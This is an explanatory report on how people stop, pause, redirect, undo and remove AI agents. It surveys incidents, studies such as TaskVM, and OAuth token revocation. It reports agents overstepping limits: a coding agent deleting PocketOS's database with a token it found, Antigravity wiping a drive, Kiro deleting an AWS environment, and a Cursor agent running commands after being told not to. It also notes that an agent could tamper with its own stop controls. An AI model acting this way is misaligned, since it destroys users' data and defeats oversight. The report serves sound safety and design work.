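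The design fault was that the same chat box handled both ordinary instructions and the emergency stop, and nothing showed users which they had sent. The stop command was a hidden affordance, a working function with no visible sign. It worked only when typed as a single bare word, so it failed people who reacted naturally and wrote a clear sentence.

A longer list of stop phrases makes this less likely but does not remove the fault. OpenClaw (2026) still requires the stop phrase to be the entire message, presumably because a looser rule would cancel the task whenever someone wrote "stop the newsletters from reaching my inbox". The 20 English phrases on OpenClaw's current help page do not include "stop deleting my emails", and they no longer include "wait", which used to work.

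OpenClaw's current documentation, *Steering queue*, warns that asking the agent to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the task has stopped. OpenClaw handles recognised stop commands separately and reports the result. By default, it now tries to pass ordinary messages to the agent during a task, but they do not interrupt a command that is already running. One command in Yue's screenshot included the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that loop ran inside a single command, an ordinary message would still reach the agent too late today.

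### Asking the agent to stop and ending its process

Yue regained control by using a different kind of stop, one that did not depend on the model.

| Control | What carries it out | What it ends | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary message | The language model, after it receives the message | Nothing directly | The current command, and the rest of the plan if the model misreads the request |
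| A recognised stop command | OpenClaw's own code | The current task, queued messages and any helper agents | OpenClaw itself, ready for a new task |
| Ending the processes | The computer's operating system | The running program | Actions that email or other online services have already accepted |

Ending the process works even if the model has lost or misunderstood its instructions. It is like unplugging a smart speaker, with the similar drawback that the owner loses any useful work in progress. It can also leave a file or an account half-changed, so a milder way to stop the agent is better when it works.

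All Things How describes one command that closes OpenClaw's gateway, the program that handles messages to the agent, and another that tests whether the gateway still responds. If it responds after being closed, a second copy is probably running. These commands suit people who are comfortable with a terminal, and someone away from home would need remote access to the computer to run them.

A stop command can also fail because the sender lacks permission. OpenClaw's gateway ignores stop commands from anyone who is not on its list of approved senders. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. The paper contrasts this with the red button on an escalator, which anyone can press.

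Stopping an agent can also cause harm, which is the objection to giving everyone a stop button. In another of the paper's scenarios, halting an agent shuts down desalination plants for days, and the people they supply have no other source of water. An unwanted stop usually does little harm with an email agent, so it makes sense to let more people stop the agent than can give it instructions. The operator of a water system would need a safe way to keep the plants running before giving anyone such a button.

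Even a stop command on a separate path can be unreliable if the program checks for it at the wrong moment. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, compares checking once per step with checking before every new action. Checking once per step has less overhead, but an action can still start if the stop arrives just after the check. The guide's standard is that the program must not start any action or send any request to the model once it has accepted a stop.

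The program should also withdraw any open requests for approval. Otherwise, someone could stop an agent, later tap "approve" on an old notification and trigger the action they had meant to prevent. The guide recommends testing the stop at each phase of a task, including while the model is writing and while an approval request is open. It also recommends repeating the tests most prone to timing errors 30 times, because a stop that works once may have worked only through lucky timing.

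### How much an agent does before it halts

A simple model shows why Yue's failed messages mattered. If an agent works at a steady rate, the number of actions it completes before it halts is

actions = rate × (time to notice + time to send a working stop + time for the stop to take effect)

The time it takes to send a stop that works includes any failed attempts. Yue sent her first order at 6:01 and her last at 6:03, so she spent between one and three minutes trying different wordings, and she still had to reach the computer.

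In an invented example, an agent moves 30 wanted emails a minute to the trash.

| Invented situation | Time to notice | Time to send a working stop | Time to take effect | Emails moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user presses a stop button on the phone | 120 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 70 |
| The user types messages that fail, then runs to the computer | 120 seconds | 215 seconds | 5 seconds | 170 |
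| The phone alerts the user early, and the user presses the button | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 20 |

A stop button on the phone would save this user 100 emails, and the early alert would save another 50. Making the stop instant would save only two or three, a similarly small gain to the one in the earlier example of the wrong invoices.

The model treats all actions as equally harmful, although deleting one contract may matter more than deleting a thousand newsletters. It also assumes that the agent still has work left when the stop arrives. If the whole job takes less time than the three delays combined, the stop arrives too late to prevent anything.

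### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had no realistic chance to stop its coding agent. On 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the company's live database with a single request to Railway, the firm that hosted the database. The founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this took nine seconds. The agent was built into the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

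Crane's account of the events has four steps:

1. The agent was working in a test environment and found that a login credential did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent the request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

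The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

A better stop button would not have helped, because nobody could have noticed the request, understood it and pressed a button in nine seconds. Written rules didn't help either. The agent had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, and as far as Crane reports, it had not lost them the way Yue's agent lost hers. In what Crane calls its confession, the agent quoted one of the rules it had broken.

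Railway could have allowed more time to reverse the deletion. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that people who deleted a volume through the company's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, while requests sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both, so a customer in the same position would have two days to notice the mistake instead of nine seconds. Railway also recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports, so the loss that Crane first described was not permanent.

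Crane also mentions a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed the failure to a critical bug. Faster message delivery would not have been enough here because the agent did receive the order, which may not have happened in Yue's case.

### What 695 reported failures can show

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in a much larger set of incidents. They began with 3,754 records in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. To find cases involving agents, they searched for product names, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the original reports and kept 695 in which a person was harmed while using or encountering an agent.

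The study uses a broad definition of "agent" that includes companion chatbots such as Replika. Two researchers identified 12 types of failure from the reports. They also coded each incident by level of autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user was involved in everything the agent contributed. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent acted on its own between the user's instructions or approvals.

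Three of the 12 types concern stopping.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control: the user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 | A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database during an explicit freeze on changes |
| No timely intervention: the user can see the failure but has no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 | PocketOS |
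| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent, or to hand over to a person, does not restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 | Yue's inbox |

To test the coding, both researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure, so other people using the same definitions would probably sort most of the reports similarly.

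Even with reliable coding, the counts can't be converted into failure rates, because neither collection records how many tasks agents carried out or how many times people tried to stop them. Seventeen failed stops could come from a hundred attempts or from ten million. People also have little reason to report a stop that worked, so the data include almost none of the successes. Severe cases, consumer products and stories in English are probably overrepresented.

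Adding the three counts also doesn't give the total number of incidents, because one incident can belong to several types. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found that 23 belonged in the study. If the rest of those records were similar, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, about a quarter of the relevant ones.

Of the 60 cases without time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy, although high-autonomy cases make up only about a third of the collection. This fits the PocketOS case and the stopping model, since an agent that takes many steps between a user's instructions can finish before anyone reacts. But most of the high-autonomy cases are recent, so the difference may partly reflect newer products or changes in what journalists report. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common each type is.

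Many of the 42 failed interventions were unlike Yue's. Twenty-five involved low autonomy, mostly conversations in which a chatbot persisted after the user objected. For example, some Replika users received more sexual messages after rejecting earlier ones. That is a serious failure, but those users could still close the app, which would not necessarily have stopped Yue's agent.

### Regaining control from outside

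Wang and colleagues report that people who regained control of an agent generally did so through something other than the interface they used to instruct it. Yue had to end the processes on her computer. In an older case, an Amazon Alexa device in Germany began playing loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and it played until police entered the apartment and unplugged it.

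There is less evidence for this pattern than for the 12 types. Wang and colleagues cite three incidents, the third of which involved an Australian telecommunications company whose software kept sending out technicians by mistake. They did not code how each incident ended, so they cannot say what share of people regained control from outside. Successes are missing here too, including the times when a stop button in an app worked, so outside controls may look more necessary than they are.

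The finding still gives designers a good reason to provide a control outside the model. A stop that depends on the model can fail for the same reason as the task. For example, a model that has misread one instruction may misread the next. A control that works through the operating system or the power supply avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues also argue that users need more options between letting an agent run and shutting it down. Yue might have preferred to block deletions while the agent kept making suggestions, but ending its processes stopped both.

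Companies could use activity logs to measure how well their controls work, since the logs would include the successful stops that incident reports leave out. For each stop command, they could record how long the agent took to halt and how many actions it started afterward. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends numbering events in order instead of comparing their times, because a stop and an action can occur in the same millisecond. A company should also count ordinary messages clearly meant as orders to stop, because a count of recognised commands alone would omit Yue's three attempts.

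Yue could use a control outside the agent because it ran on a computer in her home. People whose agents run on a company's servers can't get to the computer, so they have to rely on the company's stop button or cut off the agent's access to their email and other accounts, which they may be able to do from a phone.

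## Pausing, taking over and undoing the work of an agent

A person who notices one mistake in an agent's work may want the agent to wait while they fix it, or may want things put back as they were. A stop button does neither, and it ends the whole task. When Summer Yue halted the agent in her inbox by ending its programs, she also ended the useful part of its work.

### Four controls, and the action already under way

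*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and identifies two ways for users to regain control. Interruption pauses or stops the agent, while takeover lets the user operate the website or program directly. Many products also let users redirect an agent or roll back its work.

| Control | What the user does | What the agent does next |
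|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts the agent without ending the task | Waits, then continues from the same point |
| Takeover | Clicks and types in the agent's place | Continues from wherever the user leaves off |
| Redirection | Changes the goal or adds a limit during the task | Drops the parts of its plan that no longer fit |
| Rollback | Returns files, accounts or the task to an earlier state | Starts again from that state, or stops |

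Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates the first three with a car that parks itself. The driver can pause it until children have passed, steer it away from the soil around a tree, or tell it to turn earlier just this once. The car then resumes parking, unlike after an emergency stop. Herrmann adds that the driver must be able to tell whether the car has resumed, and that a system that needs constant intervention should be reconfigured or replaced.

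None of these controls determines what happens to an action already under way. Feng and colleagues point out that a system could abort the action, finish the current step or roll back what it has done. Suppose an agent is moving 300 photos to a new folder, and the user presses pause during the 141st. Aborting at once could damage that photo. Finishing the job would move the other 159, including any the user wanted to keep in place. Finishing only the current photo leaves every file intact and moves just one more, so it is usually the best choice. The user still needs to know that 141 photos have moved, because the collection is now split between two folders.

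### Taking over from ChatGPT's agent

OpenAI's agent in ChatGPT works on its own virtual computer, where it can browse websites and fill in forms. OpenAI tells users that they can interrupt it, take over its browser or stop a task at any point. When a website requires a login, the agent pauses and asks the user to choose "Take over browser" from a menu. OpenAI does not capture screenshots while the user is in control, which helps protect passwords. The user can then hand control back, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

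Someone ordering groceries could take over to log in, correct an old delivery address and hand back control. They could also redirect the agent by telling it to leave out the milk. Because the agent has no screenshots from the takeover, it presumably has to use the page it gets back to work out what changed. If a user removed an item because of an allergy but didn't say so, the agent may add it again.

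Undoing an order is harder, because it is in the shop's system and the shop decides whether the customer can cancel. OpenAI designs ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before a step, such as placing an order, that may be hard to undo or that creates a financial or legal commitment.

### How TaskVM keeps track of a task

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an experimental system that combines pausing, redirection and rollback for agents that operate ordinary apps by clicking and typing. TaskVM shows the user what should change, what must stay the same and what the apps currently display, whereas most agent interfaces show a plan or a list of steps.

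In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to postpone a project briefing by a day. TaskVM would store the task in three parts:

- **Desired state:** the calendar entry and the team announcement give the new date.
- **Preserved state:** the flight booking stays as it is.
- **Observed state:** what the calendar, announcement and booking show on the screen now.

TaskVM counts the task as complete only when the observed state matches the desired state and the preserved items have not changed. A separate verifier checks this from new screenshots instead of relying on the agent's report that it has finished. In the tests, however, the verifier and the agent ran on the same language model, so they could make the same mistake. Screenshots also can't confirm what happened outside the interface, such as whether an airline has processed a refund.

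When the user presses pause, TaskVM halts the agent at the end of the current step. It also numbers each version of the instructions and discards actions based on an older version. For example, if the user moves a briefing from Wednesday to Thursday, the version number might go from 4 to 5. If the model is still preparing to type "Wednesday", TaskVM discards that action because it is numbered 4. TaskVM cannot recall an action it has already sent to the calendar.

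TaskVM saves checkpoints of the task and a log of completed actions, but it does not copy the apps. To roll back, it uses the log to work out which actions would counteract the earlier ones, then carries them out through the apps' normal screens. Before rolling back, it shows the user which effects it can and cannot reverse.

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 automated tasks. It met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. These differences are small for so few tasks. The gap was clearer in recovery, where TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it. The other two agents failed in all eight of theirs because they had no restore command. TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as the screenshot agent, or about nine minutes per task instead of four.

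### What 37 people rated, used and achieved

In the main user study, 37 people supervised an agent through both TaskVM and a chat interface, completing three tasks with each. The order of the interfaces varied between participants. The agent's work was prerecorded, so its steps and errors were the same in both conditions. The ratings, use of the controls and task outcomes support different conclusions.

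| Kind of evidence | Measure | TaskVM | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Control over recovery, out of 7 | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Rating | Ability to stop and redirect the agent, out of 7 | 5.68 | 4.43 |
| Rating | Trust, out of 7 | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Use | People who used rollback | 11 | 2 |
| Use | Total rollbacks | 17 | 4 |
| Outcome | Correct interventions, judged at the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
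| Delay | Median time to intervene | 85.3 seconds | 65.7 seconds |

All three differences in ratings were statistically significant. People felt more able to recover from mistakes with TaskVM, but the ratings do not show whether they actually were. The researchers wrote the four questions about recovery for this study, so the answers reflect perceived control rather than a validated measure of autonomy. The agent's work was a recording, so the study could not test whether recovery would succeed with a live agent.

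The figures for use are more informative. Two of the eight tasks prompted people to undo something, but 13 of the 17 rollbacks under TaskVM happened in other tasks, where eight people chose to roll back without a prompt. Part of the difference between 11 people and two is probably due to visibility, since TaskVM displayed a rollback control and people in the chat condition steered the agent by typing. The result is still useful to designers, because a hidden undo function helps few people.

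The equal outcomes are hard to interpret. Eighteen people intervened correctly only with TaskVM, 18 did so only with the chat interface, one failed with both and nobody succeeded with both. If the two results had been independent, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how individuals intervened, but someone who intervenes well should be more likely to succeed both times. A likelier cause is the study's design, such as which tasks people received under each interface. The matching totals are therefore weak evidence that the two interfaces work equally well and no evidence that TaskVM improves results.

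The typical intervention took about 20 seconds longer with TaskVM, perhaps because people looked through the task's state before changing it. The difference was not statistically significant, and 16 of the 37 people were faster with TaskVM. An extra 20 seconds would matter if the agent kept working in the meantime, as the earlier arithmetic on stopping time shows, but much less if the user paused the agent first.

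Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live model and their own tasks, and two of them asked for automatic checkpoints where failures were likely. The returning participants' views are not typical of the whole group, because they had found TaskVM much less demanding than the chat interface, while the others had found no difference on average. The paper also reports one unresolved fault in rollback, from a separate stress test.

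### When people step in

In coding sessions, people seem to correct agents far more often after a piece of work than during it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, where a turn is the agent's work after one request. They pushed back after about 46 percent of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its code had failed. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent.

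The rate of interruption is low partly because most turns are short. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake and react. For this kind of work, a reliable undo is probably more useful than a faster stop. Programmers can also reject an agent's work more easily than most people, because most of them use version control. Only 59 percent of the code that agents produced ended up in what users saved to their projects.

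The participants were early adopters who worked in public, and a language model classified the pushback, so the exact percentages may not apply to other users. People also sometimes push back when the agent hasn't made a mistake, because some only discover what they want when they see a first attempt.

In a study by Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 20 people each completed 20 tasks with a web agent they could pause or override. They intervened to correct errors, to add preferences they had not mentioned, and to help with pages the agent could not handle, such as those with drop-down menus or tests for bots. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they could not reverse.

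Some participants then stepped in briefly and handed control back, while others intervened late and finished the task themselves. The researchers sorted people into four styles, but they chose the number of groups in advance and studied only 20 people, so other samples might divide differently. The variation is still a reason for products to make handing control back as easy as taking it. Otherwise, a user who wants to fix one field may end up doing the rest of the job.

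Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would want to intervene, so that an agent could ask the user at that moment. In a small trial, people rated agents that did this 36.8 percent more useful. Such predictions could reduce unnecessary questions, but users would still need a pause button for mistakes the model didn't predict.

People can only step in at the right time if they can follow what the agent is doing. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 12 people who used agents daily. Ten of them often watched the agent as it worked so they could catch errors, and one stopped an agent after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the record of the agent's steps hard to read, and one participant without a technical background said, "I basically trust it."

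The same team then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one that points out decisions the agent has made and answers questions about them, but cannot act on the task. In a test with 16 people, it helped them notice what they had left out of their instructions and let them discuss half-formed ideas without worrying that the agent would carry them out. It also increased their mental workload. Keeping questions separate from commands seems sensible given the inbox incident.

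### How well agents follow a change of plan

Redirecting an agent works only if it applies the new instruction to everything it has already done. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 web tasks and six language models. They let each agent complete about 60 percent of its usual steps, then sent a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a condition.

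The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55 percent of the tasks after a message added a requirement, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23 percent. Without the message, Claude Opus 4.5 would have met the final goal in only 13 percent of the tasks, so it clearly used the new information. Success rose quickly over the first ten actions after the message and then levelled off, which suggests that agents that haven't adapted by then rarely do so later.

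In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a different place. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's form, so it answered for the wrong route. A user who read only the reply could easily think the correction had worked. TaskVM compares desired and observed values, which could reveal this kind of error because the form would still show the old address.

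All six models tested date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Zou and colleagues did not compare their results with runs in which the agent had the full instructions from the start, so some of the failures may have come from difficult tasks rather than from the interruption.

### Undo needs something to go back to

In November 2025, Google's AI coding tool, Antigravity, deleted everything on a drive belonging to a photographer in Greece. The photographer, known as Tassos M, was not a developer, according to OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025). He was building an app and had to delete its cache, a store of temporary files, before restarting its server. According to AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D*, the agent ran a Windows command for removing a folder but aimed it at the entire D drive.

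The command included an option that stops Windows from asking for confirmation. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Tassos had also switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. He accepted some of the blame but argued that a tool able to issue such a command shares the responsibility. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that recovery software could not restore his media files.

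A pause button would not have helped once the command had finished. Undo works by restoring a saved state or carrying out an opposite action, and neither was possible for the lost photos and videos. An undo button would have helped only if a copy of the files had existed somewhere else.

TaskVM sorts actions into three types according to what recovery can achieve.

| Type of action | Example | What recovery can do |
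|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Writing a draft email | Clear the draft, which nobody else has seen |
| Compensatable | Sending an email with the wrong date | Send a correction, although people may have acted on the first message |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file, or completing a payment that the recipient will not return | Nothing beyond warning the user |

Whether an action can be undone or corrected often depends on the system around it. If an email program holds each message for ten seconds, sending can be undone during that time. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions has a similar effect. The content of a message also matters. A follow-up email can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't make the recipient forget a confidential salary.

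Claude Code can undo only some of its changes to files. When file checkpointing is on, it backs up a file before changing it with its editing tools, and each request from the user becomes a restore point. According to Anthropic, going back to a restore point restores the files Claude Code changed and deletes the ones it created. But Anthropic warns that this does not cover files changed by commands in Bash, a program that runs typed commands. If Claude Code deleted a folder with a typed command, as Antigravity did, the undo function might therefore have nothing to restore.

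A user who has gone back successfully several times may not expect this exception. The interface should mark such commands before they run, much as TaskVM's preview lists the effects it cannot reverse. A separate backup is even safer, provided the agent has no permission to change or delete it. Tassos would have lost little if he had kept a recent copy on a disconnected disk.

### Approval prompts and the habit of clicking yes

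The best argument for approval prompts is that some actions can't be undone, so the last chance to prevent harm is before they start. Answering a prompt takes the user a few seconds, and one could have prevented the loss of Tassos's drive. OpenAI advises people to check the website, recipient, order details and any price before they confirm.

The objection to approval prompts is that people stop reading them when nearly all are harmless. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is dangerous. The user would meet a dangerous request once every 50 days on average, and by then may well click without looking. Developers call this approval fatigue, and Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have both named it as a weakness of agents that ask often.

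Requiring people to watch has a similar problem. OpenAI says ChatGPT's agent pauses on some sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching. Feng and colleagues compare this kind of "watch mode" to rules that make drivers of partly automated cars keep their hands on the wheel, which drivers can do while thinking about something else.

Anthropic's research on its users suggests that experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may still be supervising, but by watching for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. That seems reasonable for edits they can reverse, but it would not have helped with a single command that emptied a drive.

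Products could therefore ask less often by prompting only before actions that can't be undone. A grocery agent could fill the basket without asking, then ask once before paying. The wording of the prompt matters too, because many people who are not programmers would approve a line of code they couldn't read, but most of them would stop at "Delete everything on drive D?"

This approach depends on sorting actions correctly. In its apology, Antigravity's agent described the command as an attempt to clear a project cache, which sounds harmless. If the product had relied on that description to decide whether to ask the user first, it might not have asked. The product needs to check what a command will affect using ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model's description.

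### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

Safety researchers, developers and regulators in several countries now broadly agree on a principle they call interruptibility. People should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls that let them do this. The controls should therefore work outside the model's reasoning, through the operating system or the software that runs the agent. Otherwise the model could misread an order to stop, and a capable agent might even interfere with a control that blocked its task.

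The principle allows interventions short of a complete shutdown. The software around an agent could first slow it down, then block its access to sensitive files, and shut the agent down only if those measures failed.

Governments have adopted parts of this principle. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, and to override or reverse its output. An ordinary shopping or email agent probably would not count as high-risk. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has recommended that the kill switch for OpenClaw, the program Yue used, run in a separate layer that the agent cannot alter.

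TaskVM follows the principle quite closely when it stops an agent. Its own software halts the task and rejects outdated actions whatever the model proposes next, and an outside control of this kind can guarantee that the agent starts nothing new. Rollback is less independent because TaskVM has to work through other companies' apps, which may have changed or may reject the request. For example, an outside control cannot force a shop to cancel an order.

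Whoever runs the system where an agent's action takes effect should therefore share responsibility for recovery. Google could have made Antigravity refuse to empty a drive, and an email provider can keep deleted messages for a while before erasing them. A user can do neither from the agent's chat window. Pausing an agent or rolling back its work doesn't revoke its passwords and permissions, so a user who no longer trusts it has to do that separately.

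## Removing an agent and the access it was given

Uninstalling an agent deletes a program, but much of the agent's access depends on records that other companies keep. Leo, an imaginary event planner, has an agent on his laptop that reads his email, books meetings in his calendar, edits files in his cloud storage and buys supplies with his payment card. After it orders the wrong flowers twice, he drags the app to the trash.

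| What may remain | Why it survives | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens for email, calendar and files | The services still accept them | Leo, on each service's page of connected apps, or the agent's maker |
| API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs | Copies may be in a settings folder or on the maker's servers | Leo, by cancelling the key at the service that issued it |
| Scheduled jobs | They run on the maker's servers or as a background program | Leo, in the agent's settings, or the maker |
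| Copied data | Chats, memories and search indexes are separate from the app | The maker, usually after Leo asks for deletion |
| Orders in progress | A shop has already accepted them | The shop |

Leo would do better to delete the app last, because its settings may hold the only full list of what he connected. He should first stop the scheduled jobs, then revoke the agent's access at each service. If the agent saved the card at a shop or started a subscription, Leo also has to remove the card or cancel the subscription there. Replacing the card may not stop the charges, since some banks pass the new number on to merchants that charge regularly.

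### Why deleting the app need not revoke its tokens

Agents usually connect to email and similar services through OAuth, a standard that lets one app use another without learning the user's password. Leo's agent got into his email in four steps:

1. The agent sent Leo to his email provider's website with a list of the permissions it wanted.
2. Leo signed in there and approved the list.
3. The provider issued an access token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to every request, and a refresh token.
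4. When the access token expires, often after about an hour, the agent uses the refresh token to get another without asking Leo.

Dragging an email agent's app to the trash doesn't notify the email provider, so the provider keeps accepting the agent's access and refresh tokens. A refresh token can work for months. Nobody can use the tokens if the only copies were on the user's laptop and the user has erased them, but any copies the agent's maker keeps on its servers still work.

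OAuth includes a standard request that lets an app ask a service to invalidate a token, so a well-designed uninstaller could revoke the agent's access for the user. Leo can also revoke it himself at the email provider. How soon revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, for example, explains that revoked tokens stop working at the next validation. Suppose the agent got a one-hour access token at 9:50 and Leo revokes its access at 10:00. A service that checks every request against its current records will refuse the next one, but a service that checks only the token's expiry time could let the agent continue until 10:50.

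Cancelling only an agent's access token achieves little, because the agent can use its refresh token to get a new one. Perspective's *Connected Apps* describes a disconnect button that cancels both tokens. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, would require every revocation to take effect immediately.

An agent may also use its token to get a new one for a helper agent. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that OAuth's token exchange standard does not require a lasting link between the two tokens. Whether revoking the first also revokes the second depends on the software. Vault, a program that stores credentials, normally revokes "child" tokens along with their parent, but it also allows "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and so remain valid.

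API keys are simpler but often riskier, because many never expire and any program with a copy of a key can use it. Another agent may find a forgotten credential, as PocketOS's coding agent did before it deleted the company's database.

### What OpenClaw, ChatGPT and Claude remove

The removal command for OpenClaw, the program Summer Yue used, selects only its background service by default. To remove everything from the computer, owners must also select the stored state, the workspace and the app, according to OpenClaw's *Uninstall*. Removing all of these still does not revoke the agent's access to Gmail or WhatsApp.

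Even the local cleanup can leave secret keys behind. OX Security's *You Can't Just "Delete" OpenClaw* reports tests of several ways to remove the program. Deleting keys in OpenClaw's web interface left them on the disk. A command commonly recommended online removed the program but left a folder of keys and settings. It also removed the official uninstall command, so users who later found the right instructions could not follow them. OpenClaw now documents a manual cleanup for these users. OX sells security products and has a reason to stress the danger, but any owner can check this finding by looking for the folder.

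ChatGPT users can disconnect an app in the settings. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, this stops future access through that account but does not delete chats, saved files or memories. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a conversation or memory does not disconnect the app it came from. In a workplace, a connection that an administrator set up can continue after one employee disconnects.

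Scheduled tasks have their own controls. ChatGPT, for example, can run a task whenever a new message arrives in Gmail. OpenAI says users can stop the task by pausing or deleting it, and that disconnecting Gmail also stops ChatGPT from monitoring the mailbox. Turning off the prompts that ChatGPT suggests from Google data doesn't stop the task or the monitoring, although someone uneasy about those suggestions might try that setting first.

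Anthropic says that Claude's "Disconnect" button removes access immediately. PriceLabs' *Disconnect from Claude* explains that disconnecting in Claude stops new requests but leaves the permissions at PriceLabs in place, so a user has to revoke them there to remove them fully. Kive, another service that Claude can use, calls revocation on its own site "the authoritative disconnect". Revoking access at the service is sensible for any agent, because the service decides whether to accept a token. Anthropic also allows Claude's custom connectors to use a fixed API key for services that do not use OAuth, and removing such a connector would not cancel the key.

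How much data stays behind varies even within one product. Mistral's *How can I control or delete data connected to third-party tools?* explains that the company's email and calendar connectors fetch data only on request and keep no lasting copy. Its connectors for document collections copy the content into an index, which someone has to delete.

Leftover access matters partly because attackers try to steal it. In March 2026, an intruder broke into the servers of Context AI, whose consumer product let AI agents act in people's other apps. According to the company's *Security Update* (2026), the intruder probably took some users' OAuth tokens and appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. A Vercel employee had signed up for the product with a work account and chosen "Allow All" permissions. Vercel also traces its breach to Context AI.

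Context AI shut down the product's servers after detecting the break-in, but learned only in April that tokens had probably been stolen. The theft happened before the shutdown, so closing the product did not cause it, but turning off a server cannot invalidate a token that someone has already copied. A customer who had stopped using the product without revoking its access would have been as exposed as one who used it every day.

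### Permissions that outlast their purpose

In 44 of the 695 failures that Wang and colleagues collected, people gave permission for one purpose and it later extended to something broader. Twenty-eight of the 44 were high-autonomy incidents, a much larger share than in the whole collection. An agent that moves between tasks on its own has more chances to carry old access into new work, though these counts cannot measure how common the problem is.

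In one of the high-autonomy cases, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug in December 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report quoted in The Standard, and an AWS service in mainland China was unavailable for about 13 hours.

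Amazon disputes much of this. It blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says the same mistake could have happened with any tool or by hand. The event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

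In both accounts, the role allowed too much. Amazon is probably right that a person could have caused the same outage, and its remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, applies to people as well as agents. Borrowed access also complicates removing an agent. Uninstalling Kiro would not have narrowed the role, and cancelling the role would have cut off the engineer too. If an agent has its own, narrower role, a company can withdraw that role without affecting anyone else.

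Microsoft's Copilot was one of the low-autonomy cases. Lasso, an Israeli security company, found text from one of its private code repositories in Copilot's answers. The repository had once been public on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Microsoft's search engine Bing had saved a copy, according to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025).

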